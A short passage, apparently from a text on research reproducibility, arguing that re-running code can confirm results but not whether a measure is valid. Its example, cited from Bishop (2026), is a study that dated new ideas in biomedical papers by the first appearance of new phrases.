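The last item matters even when the code reproduces every number. In *Trust in data*, Bishop (2026) gives the example of a study of research funding that dated the ideas in biomedical papers by when their words and phrases first appeared. Re-running the code could confirm those dates, but not that a new phrase is a good sign of a new idea.
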